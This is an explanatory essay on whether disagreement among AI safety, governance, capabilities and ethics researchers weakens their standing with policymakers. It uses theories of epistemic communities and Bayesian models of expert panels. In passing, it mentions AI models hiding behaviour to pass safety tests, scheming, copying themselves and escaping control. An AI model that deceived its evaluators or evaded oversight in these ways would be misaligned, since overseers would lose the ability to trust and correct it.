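# How disagreement among AI safety researchers affects their standing with policymakers

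## The question and the research communities involved

AI safety is the effort to prevent and reduce harm from artificial intelligence through technical controls on the systems, procedures inside the organisations that build them, or public rules. People who study the subject advise legislatures, regulators and international summits, and have done so far more often since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of them expect AI to threaten human survival within years, while others regard that as fantasy. Those who share the fear also disagree about what governments should do. Some people in the field worry that these disagreements make policymakers less willing to listen to them.

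Stix and Maas (2021) turned that worry into a testable claim in *Bridging the Gap*. They assumed that a research community has much more influence on policy when it acts as a united front than when it acts as many subgroups. They also wrote that groups competing for policymakers' attention as though it were fixed may weaken the legitimacy of each other's proposals, and that public quarrels may lead policymakers to see a set of interest groups rather than an epistemic community. The political scientist Peter Haas uses "epistemic community" to mean a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. The distinction matters because legislators expect an interest group to want something and can discount its advice accordingly.

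Stix saw the process closely because she coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while writing the paper. Even so, she and Maas offered little support for the united front, which their argument takes as a premise and does not set out to prove. They cited three cases from nanotechnology, genetics and missile defence, and acknowledged that the AI policy community was too young for anyone to say clearly what effect its own divisions were having.

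Policymakers here are elected politicians, their staff, and the officials who write, pass or apply rules. A field's policy standing consists of credibility (policymakers believe its members), access (policymakers consult them) and influence (their advice changes a decision). A field or researcher can easily have one of these without the others. A professor who testifies to a committee whose members have already decided how to vote has access without influence, and she also lacks credibility if they think her forecasts are absurd. An official may trust a paper completely and never contact its author. Disagreement could therefore raise one component while lowering another, for instance if a committee invites more experts because they disagree and then believes each of them a little less.

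### Four communities

The alignment community works on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats this as the technical core of AI safety and explains why it fits badly with ordinary AI research practice. A typical AI paper shows that a system can do something and reports its average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to show that a system will *not* do something, even when hostile users provoke it or conditions change, and perhaps even when the system is hiding the behaviour. They therefore need to explain the failures that remain at a 99.9% success rate, which would be an excellent result in a typical AI paper.

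Members of this community work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at universities, and at small non-profit institutes. They publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

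The governance community works on laws, standards, institutions and treaties for AI, mostly from think tanks, university centres, government bodies and companies' policy teams. Some of its members moved from alignment research, the best-known being the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. Its new chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would still do research, but its priority was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One reader replied that the institute would probably gain little political influence and would put people off technical work.

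That exchange contains the main dispute between alignment and governance, which is whether technical work can suffice without rules. The forum essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the last word is slang for the probability of catastrophe) argues that it cannot. Its reasoning is that without regulation, companies can choose whether to use safety research. Cautious companies adopt the new techniques and slow down, reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead, and the company in the lead ends up more reckless than it would otherwise have been. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, starts from much the same fact, that the world is only as safe as its least safe model, but concludes that researchers should make safety techniques so good that using them becomes a competitive advantage. The disagreement depends on whether such techniques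 exist. If safety always slows a company down, Gleave's remedy fails and the case for regulation gets stronger.

The capabilities community consists of the researchers and companies whose main work is making AI systems more powerful. It overlaps with the alignment community, since the same firms employ both kinds of researcher and sometimes use the same methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control and also made chatbots good enough to sell. Critics therefore continue to argue that safety work inside companies speeds up the AI development it should restrain. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* sets out two positions. One is that safety research needs the most advanced models. The other is that researchers can do most of the important work with theory or with old, small models, so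 further progress in capabilities creates new dangers but few new ways to address them.

Some members of the capabilities community see little need for restraint. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes accelerationists, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who think the greatest danger is that fear and overregulation will slow AI down. Not everyone in the community shares this view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a dispute inside OpenAI in September 2026 over how far and how fast development could safely go, and quoted a man who credited Anthropic with trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The argument between governance and capabilities over the pace of development now takes place within the companies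 as well as between them and their critics.

The AI ethics community studies harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and unfair treatment. Its members work mainly in universities, advocacy groups and independent institutes, and they have two established conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and one on AI, ethics and society. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the community's ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Alignment researchers tend to explain a failure by a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective served. The ethics community is also at odds with capabilities researchers. For example, designers of a recommendation system may consider it a success because it maximises clicks, while ethics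 researchers would consider it a failure if it makes people addicted or more extreme.

The dispute that outsiders notice most is the safety–ethics divide, the separation in people, venues and priorities between work on severe or future risks and work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller trace it to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that speculation about catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Safety researchers, who think more like engineers, reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a system. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, expected each camp to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that the demand came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

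He also points out that the complaint about distraction depends on the total amount of attention being fixed. If alarm about one risk makes people take AI risks in general more seriously, some of the new attention may go to present harms as well. He cites preliminary 2023 work by Grunewald and by Friedrich that tends to support this, though he does not regard it as conclusive.

The divide carries over into governance because lawmakers have to specify which harms a law is meant to prevent. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Blueprint counts discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047 is aimed at mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy either and fail the other.

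These research communities do not form stable sides, and a minister's adviser who asked their members to list their allies would get incompatible answers. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued that AI poses no threat to human existence, while Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does. Häggström wants ethicists and safety researchers to unite against the accelerationists. The AI ethicist Émile Torres instead groups safety researchers with accelerationists, arguing that both descend from the same futurist movements and both will want superintelligence once they think it is safe.

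### What they disagree about

AI safety researchers have at least five kinds of disagreement, though commentators often treat them as one. There is no reason to expect a policymaker to react to them all alike.

Disagreement about probabilities is the easiest to see. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 percent, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, dismisses the danger. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on If Anyone Builds It supporting a book that predicts catastrophe, argues that nobody should find the split comforting, because experts in a mature technical field do not differ this much about how a machine works. In most fields, the page says, such immaturity would provide some safety, since physicists who still disputed the nature of matter could not have built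 a bomb, but AI companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding them. This is a good argument against complacency, but it does not show how large the risk is, as the page more or less concedes when it tells readers to weigh the arguments for themselves.

The numbers reflect deeper disagreement about methods and admissible evidence. Stix and Maas ask whether the failures of today's systems show on a small scale what could go wrong with far more capable ones, or whether extrapolating that far is unjustified. More data alone will not settle this. Navaie notes that a model that passes a safety test may have passed because it was hiding its behaviour, so researchers with different starting assumptions can read the same result in opposite ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) concludes that the common contrast between "concrete"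 harms and "speculative" risks is a matter of degree, because claims about AI's effects on society also require considerable theory.

Researchers can agree on both of these matters and still differ over priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research aims that its contributors all endorsed, but states that they did not all agree on how to rank them. Sometimes the aims conflict. Jha and colleagues separate three things that people call alignment: a system that does its tasks reliably, a system that does not worsen social ills, and a system that will not try to take control from humans. Reducing a chatbot's tendency to make things up serves the first two, but someone worried about the third may object because a better-informed model is also better at scheming.

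Disagreement about policy is the kind legislators encounter most directly, and it is only loosely related to the other kinds. Two people who both fear extinction may still want different policies, one a worldwide halt and the other better engineering. People with different concerns can also support the same policy, and Stix and Maas built their proposal on this. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why. One of their examples is limits on AI-generated disinformation, which appeal both to people worried about current elections and to people worried that a society unable to reason together will mishandle a later crisis. A united front of this sort would need agreement only on a few measures.

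Open hostility is different because it concerns the other side's motives or competence. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, said that the ethics and safety communities "despise each other". Häggström accuses Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru of maliciously cutting short a remark by Hinton. Hinton had called superhuman AI a graver threat than discrimination, then added that discrimination needed urgent attention, which they left out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that confrontation can usefully show whose evidence people treat as authoritative. At its worst, it consists of calling the founders of AI safety malign and accusing ethics researchers of denying what AI can do. A committee may learn something from two witnesses who give different probabilities, but it probably learns little from two who accuse each other of bad faith, except to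 trust both less.

### A field without a paradigm

Some alignment researchers explain the depth of these disputes with an idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared problems, methods and standards of proof that guide a mature science. Students learn a paradigm by working through accepted examples. In a pre-paradigmatic field, one that does not yet have a paradigm, rival schools dispute the basics and each has to argue for its foundations afresh.

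The description fits alignment fairly well. Some researchers design machines that learn human preferences by observation. Others look for a mathematical account of what an agent is, and others try to make existing machine-learning methods safe. These groups have no agreed test for which approach is succeeding, and the superhuman systems that would provide one do not exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies Kuhn's term to the related disputes over when AI will match human abilities, where forecasters lack shared standards of evidence.

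The label affects whether alignment researchers can present a united front. Some want the field to build consensus on its foundations deliberately, by stating assumptions and holding conferences about them. Others answer that in Kuhn's account a paradigm wins followers by solving problems that everyone already recognises as pressing, so a conference cannot create one by agreement. If they are right, alignment researchers cannot honestly follow advice to speak with one voice about the science, although they could still follow it on particular policies.

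### Three rival answers

The first possible answer, from Stix and Maas, is that disunity weakens a field's standing. If so, we would expect policymakers with similar politics and under similar pressures to believe, consult or follow a divided field less than a united one.

Another view is that disagreement is harmless or even useful. Stix and Maas themselves call diversity generally good for a science. Wang calls "safety" a boundary object, a sociologist's term for something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on its definition. Wang's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil rights, jobs and biological weapons together. Jha and colleagues go further and want researchers to explain their differences to policymakers. They note that the European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but that its auditing provisions do not distinguish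 between different meanings of alignment. A test for demographic bias has little in common with a test for whether a model can copy itself, so an official unaware of the dispute may order the wrong one. If this view is right, policymakers can use disagreement when someone explains it to them, and a field that hides it gives worse advice.

The remaining possibility is that researchers' standing depends mostly on interests and political demand. On this view, governments listen to experts whose advice suits them, and those that want to do nothing use expert disagreement as a pretext. The Singapore Consensus offers some indirect support. It states that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. If interests decide the matter, a united field should lose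 about as often as a divided one when powerful groups oppose it, and a divided field should still win when politicians already want what one faction proposes.

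## What sociologists say about unity and expert authority

Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would see quarrelling AI researchers as a set of interest groups. Their contrast between interest groups and an epistemic community comes from Haas (1992), whose *Introduction* opened a journal issue on how experts shape international agreements. Haas explained what holds such a community together and how its members come to influence governments. Political scientists have since extended and criticised his account. Some scholars of science and policy argue instead that political conflict makes experts disagree.

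### From uncertainty to influence

Each of the four things that members of an epistemic community share has its own part in Haas's account:

1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, from which they work out what a given policy would do;
3. tests of validity, meaning criteria set within the group for deciding which claims to accept;
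4. a policy aim, to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off.

Members of an epistemic community can come from different disciplines and argue intensely, though Haas expected their arguments to end in a new consensus. Economists as a whole do not qualify, because they share methods but not values, though a school such as the Keynesians might. An interest group does not qualify either, because its members share values and aims but do not agree on causes. Haas thought members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. If he is right, a minister has some reason to trust an epistemic community more, since its members would stop advising her once they found they were wrong.

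Experts gain influence when a government does not know what to do. Officials often do not notice how little they understand until a crisis, or a scientific finding that reaches the news, forces them to. Leaders then cannot easily tell who their allies will be or which choice will keep them in power, and standing procedures may break down. So they turn to specialists, who can explain what is causing the problem, how it connects with other problems, and who would win or lose from each response. Specialists also influence the decision by ruling options out. Some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can shape policy long after the crisis has passed.

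Haas accepted that the distribution of power among states strongly limits what experts can achieve, and that politicians sometimes ask for advice only to justify a decision or to have someone to blame. Politicians may also use probability figures as a reason to wait and leave the problem to their successors.

Haas wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into contending factions, politics has tended to settle the issue more than technical merit has. This partly supports Stix and Maas's premise. But Haas was summarising earlier studies of science policy, which he noted had found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived at best. A field could therefore end its divisions and still have little effect on policy. He also warned that a consensus can be wrong, so experts might gain influence by agreeing on a mistake.

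### Cross's hypothesis about cohesion

Most writers who followed Haas asked whether an epistemic community existed in a given case, but Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, asked how strong it was. She hypothesized that the more internally cohesive an epistemic community is, the more likely it is to have strong influence on policy. She calls this a hypothesis throughout and leaves testing it to later research. Her article uses illustrations and her earlier case studies, but it does not compare cohesive and divided groups under similar conditions.

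Her main reason is that when recognised professionals take the same position, people often see it as more legitimate, because it appears to come from a reasoned consensus among those best placed to know. She also cites research on policy networks, where personal relationships and a sense of community have long seemed to matter. People who know and trust one another can settle their differences among themselves, then present policymakers with an agreed position.

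Cross proposes four measures of cohesion: how a group selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. A group can be weak on one and strong on the others. In her examples from Brussels, ambassadors to the European Union have instructions from home and strong incentives to bargain hard, but their common culture leads them to deliberate and then persuade their own governments. When senior EU military officials have instructions that conflict with an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send deputies to read the instructions out.

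Cohesion in this sense depends more on ties and norms than on identical opinions. Cross says a socially cohesive group can overcome initial disagreement on substance. Two alignment researchers who give very different probabilities of catastrophe might therefore belong to a cohesive community, provided they accept the same rules of argument and keep meeting. On Cross's account, the contempt Aaronson described between safety and ethics researchers would do more damage than any gap between forecasts.

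The military example also shows a drawback of unity, since the officials who objected were the ones who stayed away. A field's single voice may be that of its senior members. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, a review of the research that followed Haas, describes a study of legal scholars in which the speaker's identity mattered as well as the content. Project Syndicate's *Risky Advice*, written after the Fukushima nuclear accident, argues that people too often think expert opinion is most useful to policymakers as a single definitive interpretation, and that experts respond by understating their uncertainty. Unity obtained in this way could raise a field's credibility for a time and then badly damage it after a surprise.

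Cross also compiled a table of the conditions under which other scholars had found expert groups persuasive, and cohesion is only a small part of it. Experts are more persuasive when an issue is new or complex, or when a crisis has made decision-makers unhappy with past policy. They need access to all the top decision-makers. They influence the terms of the early debate more than the final decision, and technical details more than broad political beliefs. It also helps if they have respected quantitative data, study nature rather than society, or pursue aims that fit the norms of existing institutions. A group is also more persuasive when competing networks are less cohesive or less sure of what they want.

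AI safety meets only some of the conditions on this list. The technology is new and complex, which should help, but the effects in dispute are largely social, and there is no agreed estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. The condition about rivals makes cohesion partly relative, so a divided safety field might still prevail over companies that are also divided. Anyone who blames a defeat on disunity has to consider the other conditions first.

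Cross disputes Haas's view that crises are central to experts' influence. She argues that uncertainty is the normal state of international politics and that more of it does not necessarily give experts more influence. A group that wants to be heard in a crisis may need to earn its reputation beforehand. Her later article, *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, examined the European Defence Agency and the EU's intelligence analysis centre. Both employ high-level security experts, but she concluded that neither group forms an epistemic community. Other Brussels groups, including diplomats and military experts, had moved security policy further than member states' initial preferences would suggest. Expertise and a shared employer were evidently not enough to create an epistemic community, so the safety staff of one AI company may not be a united body either.

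### Bargaining, access and demand

David Toke and Ronald Krebs think writers in this tradition overstate what experts achieve, partly by assuming that experts have easy access to policymakers. Toke adds that governments may know more than outside experts about handling a crisis. Krebs accepts that experts might dominate technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution, but doubts that leaders learn about the basic issues from them. He also suspects that some experts are serving their careers or their countries. Cross replies that many epistemic communities sit inside government or began when officials brought experts together, so access is often not an obstacle.

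That reply answers the point about access but creates a problem for her hypothesis. Dunlop separates expert communities that formed in the research world from "governmental" ones, whose members decision-makers picked to justify a policy they had already chosen or to calm debate over an emotive issue. One of her examples is the Delors Committee, whose experts worked out how to achieve the European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. Such a group can look cohesive and influential even though neither caused the other. Its members were chosen because they agreed, and the policy goes through because the government wanted it. A minister could produce the same appearance by appointing an AI panel from a single faction.

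James Sebenius, writing in the same journal issue as Haas, objected that persuasion is seldom enough. He called the people who share an expert group's beliefs its "natural coalition" and argued that they usually have to bargain with others to turn it into a "winning coalition". Dunlop agrees that experts may need allies with more political skill, but warns that scholars who study experts only as members of such coalitions stop asking how the experts' own beliefs form and change. Cross answers Sebenius that a strong professional culture can keep people deliberating when they might have bargained, as her ambassadors did. His objection still stands, because her ambassadors were dealing with one another, whereas he was concerned with outsiders who do not share the culture.

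If Sebenius is right, AI researchers could stay divided over the science and still win on a particular measure. The limited agreement that Stix and Maas proposed is much closer to a winning coalition than to an epistemic community, since its members need not share causal beliefs or tests of validity.

Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, studied experts who failed. They supported health technology assessment, in which specialists weigh the medical, economic, ethical and legal evidence on a treatment to help governments decide what public budgets should cover. These supporters formed an international community that met all four of Haas's criteria. National groups in Poland and the Czech Republic each tried to persuade their government to adopt the method.

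The Polish group succeeded much as Haas would have predicted. It ran workshops and training for officials, and then some of its leading members gained influence in the health ministry. They convinced the minister that assessment would solve the urgent problems of complying with a European directive and defining a basic package of health services. Poland set up an agency in 2005. The Czech group also sought an agency but did not get one.

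Löblová conducted 77 interviews with key people in health policy for her doctoral research. She concluded that the experts had a clear influence in both countries, but that policymakers' lack of demand for expert input held the Czech group back. The first Czech decision-makers to consider an agency favoured it, but a new health minister found a simpler way to get the expertise he needed. Löblová uses "demand" to cover more than Haas's uncertainty. Officials may want experts to solve a pressing problem, to make a decision look legitimate, or to support a position they already hold.

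She thinks experts who fail are too quick to blame themselves, usually by deciding that they must communicate better. Calls for AI researchers to unite could be another version of that mistake. But her evidence does not rule out disunity as a cause of failure. It covers two countries and one policy, and in the Czech case the organisations that pay for care and the makers of medical devices also opposed an agency. She lists weak cohesion among the possible causes of the long delay in adopting assessment at the European level, and leaves the choice between them to further research.

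Such research is difficult. Dunlop found 638 works that cite Haas's essay, but few had checked whether the experts in question shared the four kinds of belief. Christensen (2020), in *Expert knowledge and policymaking*, explains that even when a government does what experts recommended, the reason may be that a more powerful group wanted the same thing. To avoid mistaking this for expert influence, researchers can trace a case from the experts' first preferences to the final decision, looking at the experts' access, their arguments and the officials' responses, but they can do so for only a handful of cases at a time.

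### When politics produces the disagreement

David Collingridge and Colin Reeve argued in *Science Speaks to Power* (1986) that politics largely determines whether experts agree. The sources discussed so far treat agreement as something experts bring to politics. Chemicals are one area where governments rely heavily on science. Collingridge notes in *The Limits of Science for Policy* that the chemical industry's success since the Second World War has made it necessary to control many hundreds of chemicals.

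Collingridge and Reeve argued that scientists can agree in ordinary research because they choose problems they can solve, work within a discipline whose members share standards, and lose little if a conjecture turns out to be wrong. Research on policy questions lacks all three advantages. Politicians set the problem, several disciplines claim it, and a mistake may lead to deaths or large financial losses. If powerful interests want different policies, each side pays for close scrutiny of the other's evidence. Every study has flaws, so the critics find some, and the dispute never ends.

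Some sociologists have argued that when all the important interests want the same policy, nobody has much reason to look for flaws, and weak evidence passes as settled science. The agreement policymakers see among experts may therefore result from a lack of scrutiny. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI researchers to show a united front, because on this view a consensus earns trust only if someone with a motive to break it has tried and failed.

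Daniel Sarewitz's *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) explains these controversies mainly through people's values. He argued that nature is complicated enough for several disciplines to study the same problem competently and reach results that favour different policies. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, molecular biologists tended to emphasise precise control over plants, while ecologists emphasised possible spread through ecosystems. People who already favoured or opposed the crops could each cite sound research, and further studies gave both sides more to cite. Sarewitz concluded that politicians should argue openly about values first and then ask scientists how to reach the goals they have chosen.

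Several cases in Dunlop's review fit this account. Expert communities in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence on cattle growth hormones in contrasting ways, and each side used its own experts to justify its policy. A survey of nuclear scientists found that their policy preferences varied with their politics and country. According to one body of research that Christensen cites, officials use expert knowledge more strategically when an issue is politically prominent.

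Another of Dunlop's cases shows a limit to the argument. In South Africa, a "counter-epistemic community" offered the government a fundamentally different understanding of AIDS from the one most medical researchers held. Politicians could find experts to support either position, but that did not make the positions equally good.

Politics can explain only part of the disagreement about AI. Stix and Maas described the field's divisions in 2021, well before ChatGPT made AI pressing for most legislators, and alignment researchers have plenty to dispute regardless of politics because their field lacks a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Sarewitz could reply that they held conflicting values all along. Collingridge and Reeve could make that reply less easily, because they attribute the scrutiny to rival interests with something at stake. Their argument would better explain why an existing dispute became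 louder or more technical once companies faced legislation that could cost them money.

### Rivalry for authority and the organisation of a field

Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" in 1983 for efforts to define who and what counts as real science. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn concluded that scientists move the boundary to suit the occasion, whether to claim authority in new areas, to expel rivals as frauds or amateurs, or to protect their independence from outsiders.

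Boundary work helps explain the tone of disputes in AI. When ethics and safety researchers dismiss each other's work as speculative or vague, each side is claiming the right to define the subject. Either side may be correct, but a legislator who hears that the other side is not doing science learns more about their rivalry than about the risk. Dunlop also applies the idea to relations between experts and politicians. Experts who stress how different they are from decision-makers strengthen their claim to be the only people who know, and decision-makers may then consult them mainly to borrow that authority.

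The sociologist Richard Whitley explained divisions within a field by how it organises its work. In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) he compared fields on two scales. Task uncertainty is high when researchers cannot predict what their methods will produce or agree on which problems matter. Mutual dependence is high when they need one another's results and approval to make a career. Physicists after 1945 had low uncertainty and high dependence, so they built on a common body of theory. Management studies had high uncertainty and low dependence. Its researchers pursued scattered projects, and outsiders had a good deal of say over what counted as a contribution.

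By these measures, alignment research is closer to management studies. Uncertainty is high because the field has no agreed test for success. Dependence is low because researchers who write blogs or work for companies can win readers and salaries without convincing a rival school of thought. Whitley's scheme suggests that courtesy and joint conferences would change little while this remains true. It also suggests that policymakers and donors could help decide which alignment research counts as good, because no established group of specialists can keep them out.

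### The AI communities and Haas's four elements

Dunlop complained that Haas never said which of his four elements matters most, though she reads him as treating causal beliefs and tests of validity as the two that every epistemic community must have. Christensen points out that applying the definition requires detailed evidence about what people believe, which is seldom available. Any comparison of the AI communities therefore has to rely on what their members publish and do, and some members of each will be exceptions.

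| Element | Alignment and governance | Alignment and capabilities | Governance and capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Mostly shared: both put avoiding severe harm ahead of speed | Partly shared: many want AI to be safe and useful, but accelerationists fear delay more than the technology | Partly shared: they differ over how much progress to give up for safety |
| Causal beliefs | Partly shared: many foresee the same dangers but dispute whether technical work can reduce them without rules | Partly shared: they agree on how training works and dispute whether more powerful systems would escape control | Mostly not shared: they dispute whether competition makes companies reckless and whether regulation would help |
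| Tests of validity | Mostly not shared: one relies on experiments and proofs, the other on legal and political analysis | Partly shared: both experiment on models, but alignment researchers also have to rule out hidden behaviour | Mostly not shared: one relies on legal and political analysis, the other on measured performance |
| Policy aim | Partly shared: both want lower risk, through a halt for some and better engineering for others | Partly shared: some in each want safety methods that companies will adopt by choice | Mostly not shared: they disagree over binding limits, though some company staff also want a slower pace |

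No pair of groups shares all four elements. Alignment and governance researchers are closest in values but have different tests of validity, and on Dunlop's reading, shared tests are one of the two essential elements. Haas classed groups that share interests but dispute the knowledge behind them as interest groups, so Stix and Maas's fear about how policymakers would see the field follows directly from his scheme. Alignment and capabilities researchers agree more on evidence, which makes them look more like members of one profession with different goals.

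A smaller group might still qualify as an epistemic community, as the Keynesians did among economists. Researchers who want an international halt to AI development have similar values, a similar account of the danger and the same policy aim. They would come close to Haas's definition if they also agreed on what would prove them wrong and officials recognised their expertise. They would still face rivals with their own evidence, and Cross expects each epistemic community to find success harder when several present conflicting evidence.

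### Predictions for AI policy

If Haas is right, governments will follow AI researchers on questions where the researchers agree about causes and evidence, especially after a shock, and will decide other questions by political strength. Cross's hypothesis implies that researchers who train together and meet often will have more influence than a looser group with equal expertise and access, even if the two groups start with equally varied opinions. Löblová's cases suggest that researchers will gain influence when a minister needs what they offer and lose it when a new minister does not, even if their level of agreement stays the same.

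Collingridge and Reeve would expect experts' disputes to sharpen as a bill nears a vote and companies stand to lose more, and to stay mild over rules that cost nobody much. In Sarewitz's view, better research on AI will give both sides arguments, and the dispute will narrow only after politicians choose between the values behind it. Gieryn's work implies that rival groups will try harder to discredit each other as scientists when more government money and more advisory posts are available. Whitley's scheme implies that appeals for unity will achieve little until alignment researchers need one another's approval to succeed, or have tests whose results their rivals must accept.

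## Models of a policymaker who hears divided experts

Sociologists who study real experts can seldom separate the effect of unity from other influences. Economists and philosophers avoid this problem by building models in which they specify how an imaginary policymaker reasons and what the experts know, then work out what follows. These models can show how much a divided panel ought to change a reasonable person's views and which assumptions the answer depends on, but not how actual policymakers behave.

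### Counting the experts

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous. She asks ten experts whether it is. Each is right 70% of the time, so each says yes with probability 70% if the system is dangerous and 30% if it is safe. Seven say yes and three say no.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. An expert is 7/3 times as likely to say yes if the danger is real as if it is not, so each yes multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each no multiplies them by 3/7. The three noes cancel three of the seven yeses, leaving four. The odds become 1/9 × (7/3)⁴, or about 3.29 to 1, and the probability is 3.29/4.29, or about 77%.

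The divided panel has therefore raised her estimate from 10% to 77%. Four experts who all said yes would have raised it by the same amount, because only the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers matters.

The multiplication is valid only if the experts judge independently, meaning that once we know whether the system is dangerous, knowing one expert's answer does not help us predict another's. Experts who trained together and rely on the same tests do not judge independently. In the extreme case, all the members of a camp share a single judgement, which is right 70% of the time, and the policymaker should count the camp as one expert.

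| How she counts | What she hears | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent experts | Seven yes, three no | 1/9 × (7/3)⁴ ≈ 3.29 | 77% |
| Ten independent experts | Ten yes | 1/9 × (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 532 | 99.8% |
| One voice per camp | A camp of seven says yes, a camp of three says no | 1/9 × 7/3 × 3/7 ≈ 0.11 | 10% |
| One voice per camp | Ten members of a single camp say yes | 1/9 × 7/3 ≈ 0.26 | 21% |
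| One voice per camp | Two camps both say yes | 1/9 × (7/3)² ≈ 0.60 | 38% |

So the same 7–3 vote can change her opinion greatly or not at all, depending on how independently the experts reached their answers. AI researchers fall somewhere between these extremes. Safety and ethics researchers work largely apart, which is a reason to doubt that ten members of either camp hold ten independent opinions. This separation also makes agreement between the camps more informative than agreement among a larger number of researchers from one camp, provided the two camps reached their views in different ways.

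The calculation also assumes that the policymaker knows how accurate the experts are. Alignment researchers have no agreed test of success, so she would have to guess. If she lowers her guess from 70% to 60%, the 7–3 split among independent experts leaves her only 36% confident. A split can itself be a reason to lower her guess, since half the members of an evenly divided panel must be wrong. This is probably the simplest way for disagreement to reduce a field's credibility.

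However, she should not overdo the correction. When ten independent experts are each right 70% of the time, the most likely result is that seven are right and three are wrong. All ten are right less than 3% of the time.

### When unanimity is suspicious

If honest experts of this quality so rarely all agree, a policymaker who meets a unanimous panel should consider other explanations. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something has gone wrong with the whole panel, so that all ten would say yes whatever the truth. The chance of hearing ten yeses is then:

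- if the system is dangerous, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.0768;
- if the system is safe, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0500.

The first figure is only about 1.54 times the second, so unanimity raises her odds from 1/9 to about 0.17, or her probability from 10% to about 15%. A 7–3 split still raises it to 77%, because a panel with this fault could not have produced three noes. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the fault would make unanimity no more convincing than the split.

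Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the general version of this effect. In their police line-up example, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that if the police run the line-up badly, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the chance of guilt is even at the start and the chance of a bad line-up is 1%, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks below 95% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree.

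They also examined a rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges condemned him. They found that the rule made statistical sense, though they chose one of the important numbers arbitrarily and acknowledged that judges who talk to each other are not independent.

The size of the effect depends on what the fault does. If it makes each of the ten AI experts 90% likely to say yes, as in the line-up, the policymaker ends up about 22% confident after a unanimous yes and about 71% confident after a 7–3 split. Gunn and colleagues point out that if faulty evidence still slightly favours the truth, enough of it will restore confidence.

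Such faults could easily arise in AI if a minister appointed the whole panel from one faction, or if every expert relied on the same misleading safety test. The calculation also bears on the advice to present a united front. If three dissenters agree to say yes for the good of the field, a trusting policymaker's confidence rises from 77% to 99.8%. But a policymaker who suspects an arrangement will believe the panel much less than if the dissenters had voiced their disagreement, because visible dissent is some evidence that the majority were free to disagree.

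### From belief to action

A policymaker has to choose measures as well as form beliefs. Let *p* be the probability of the danger, *C* the cost of a measure and *L* the loss it would avert if the danger were real. The measure is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, a measure that costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $20 billion is worth taking if the probability of the danger is above 5%.

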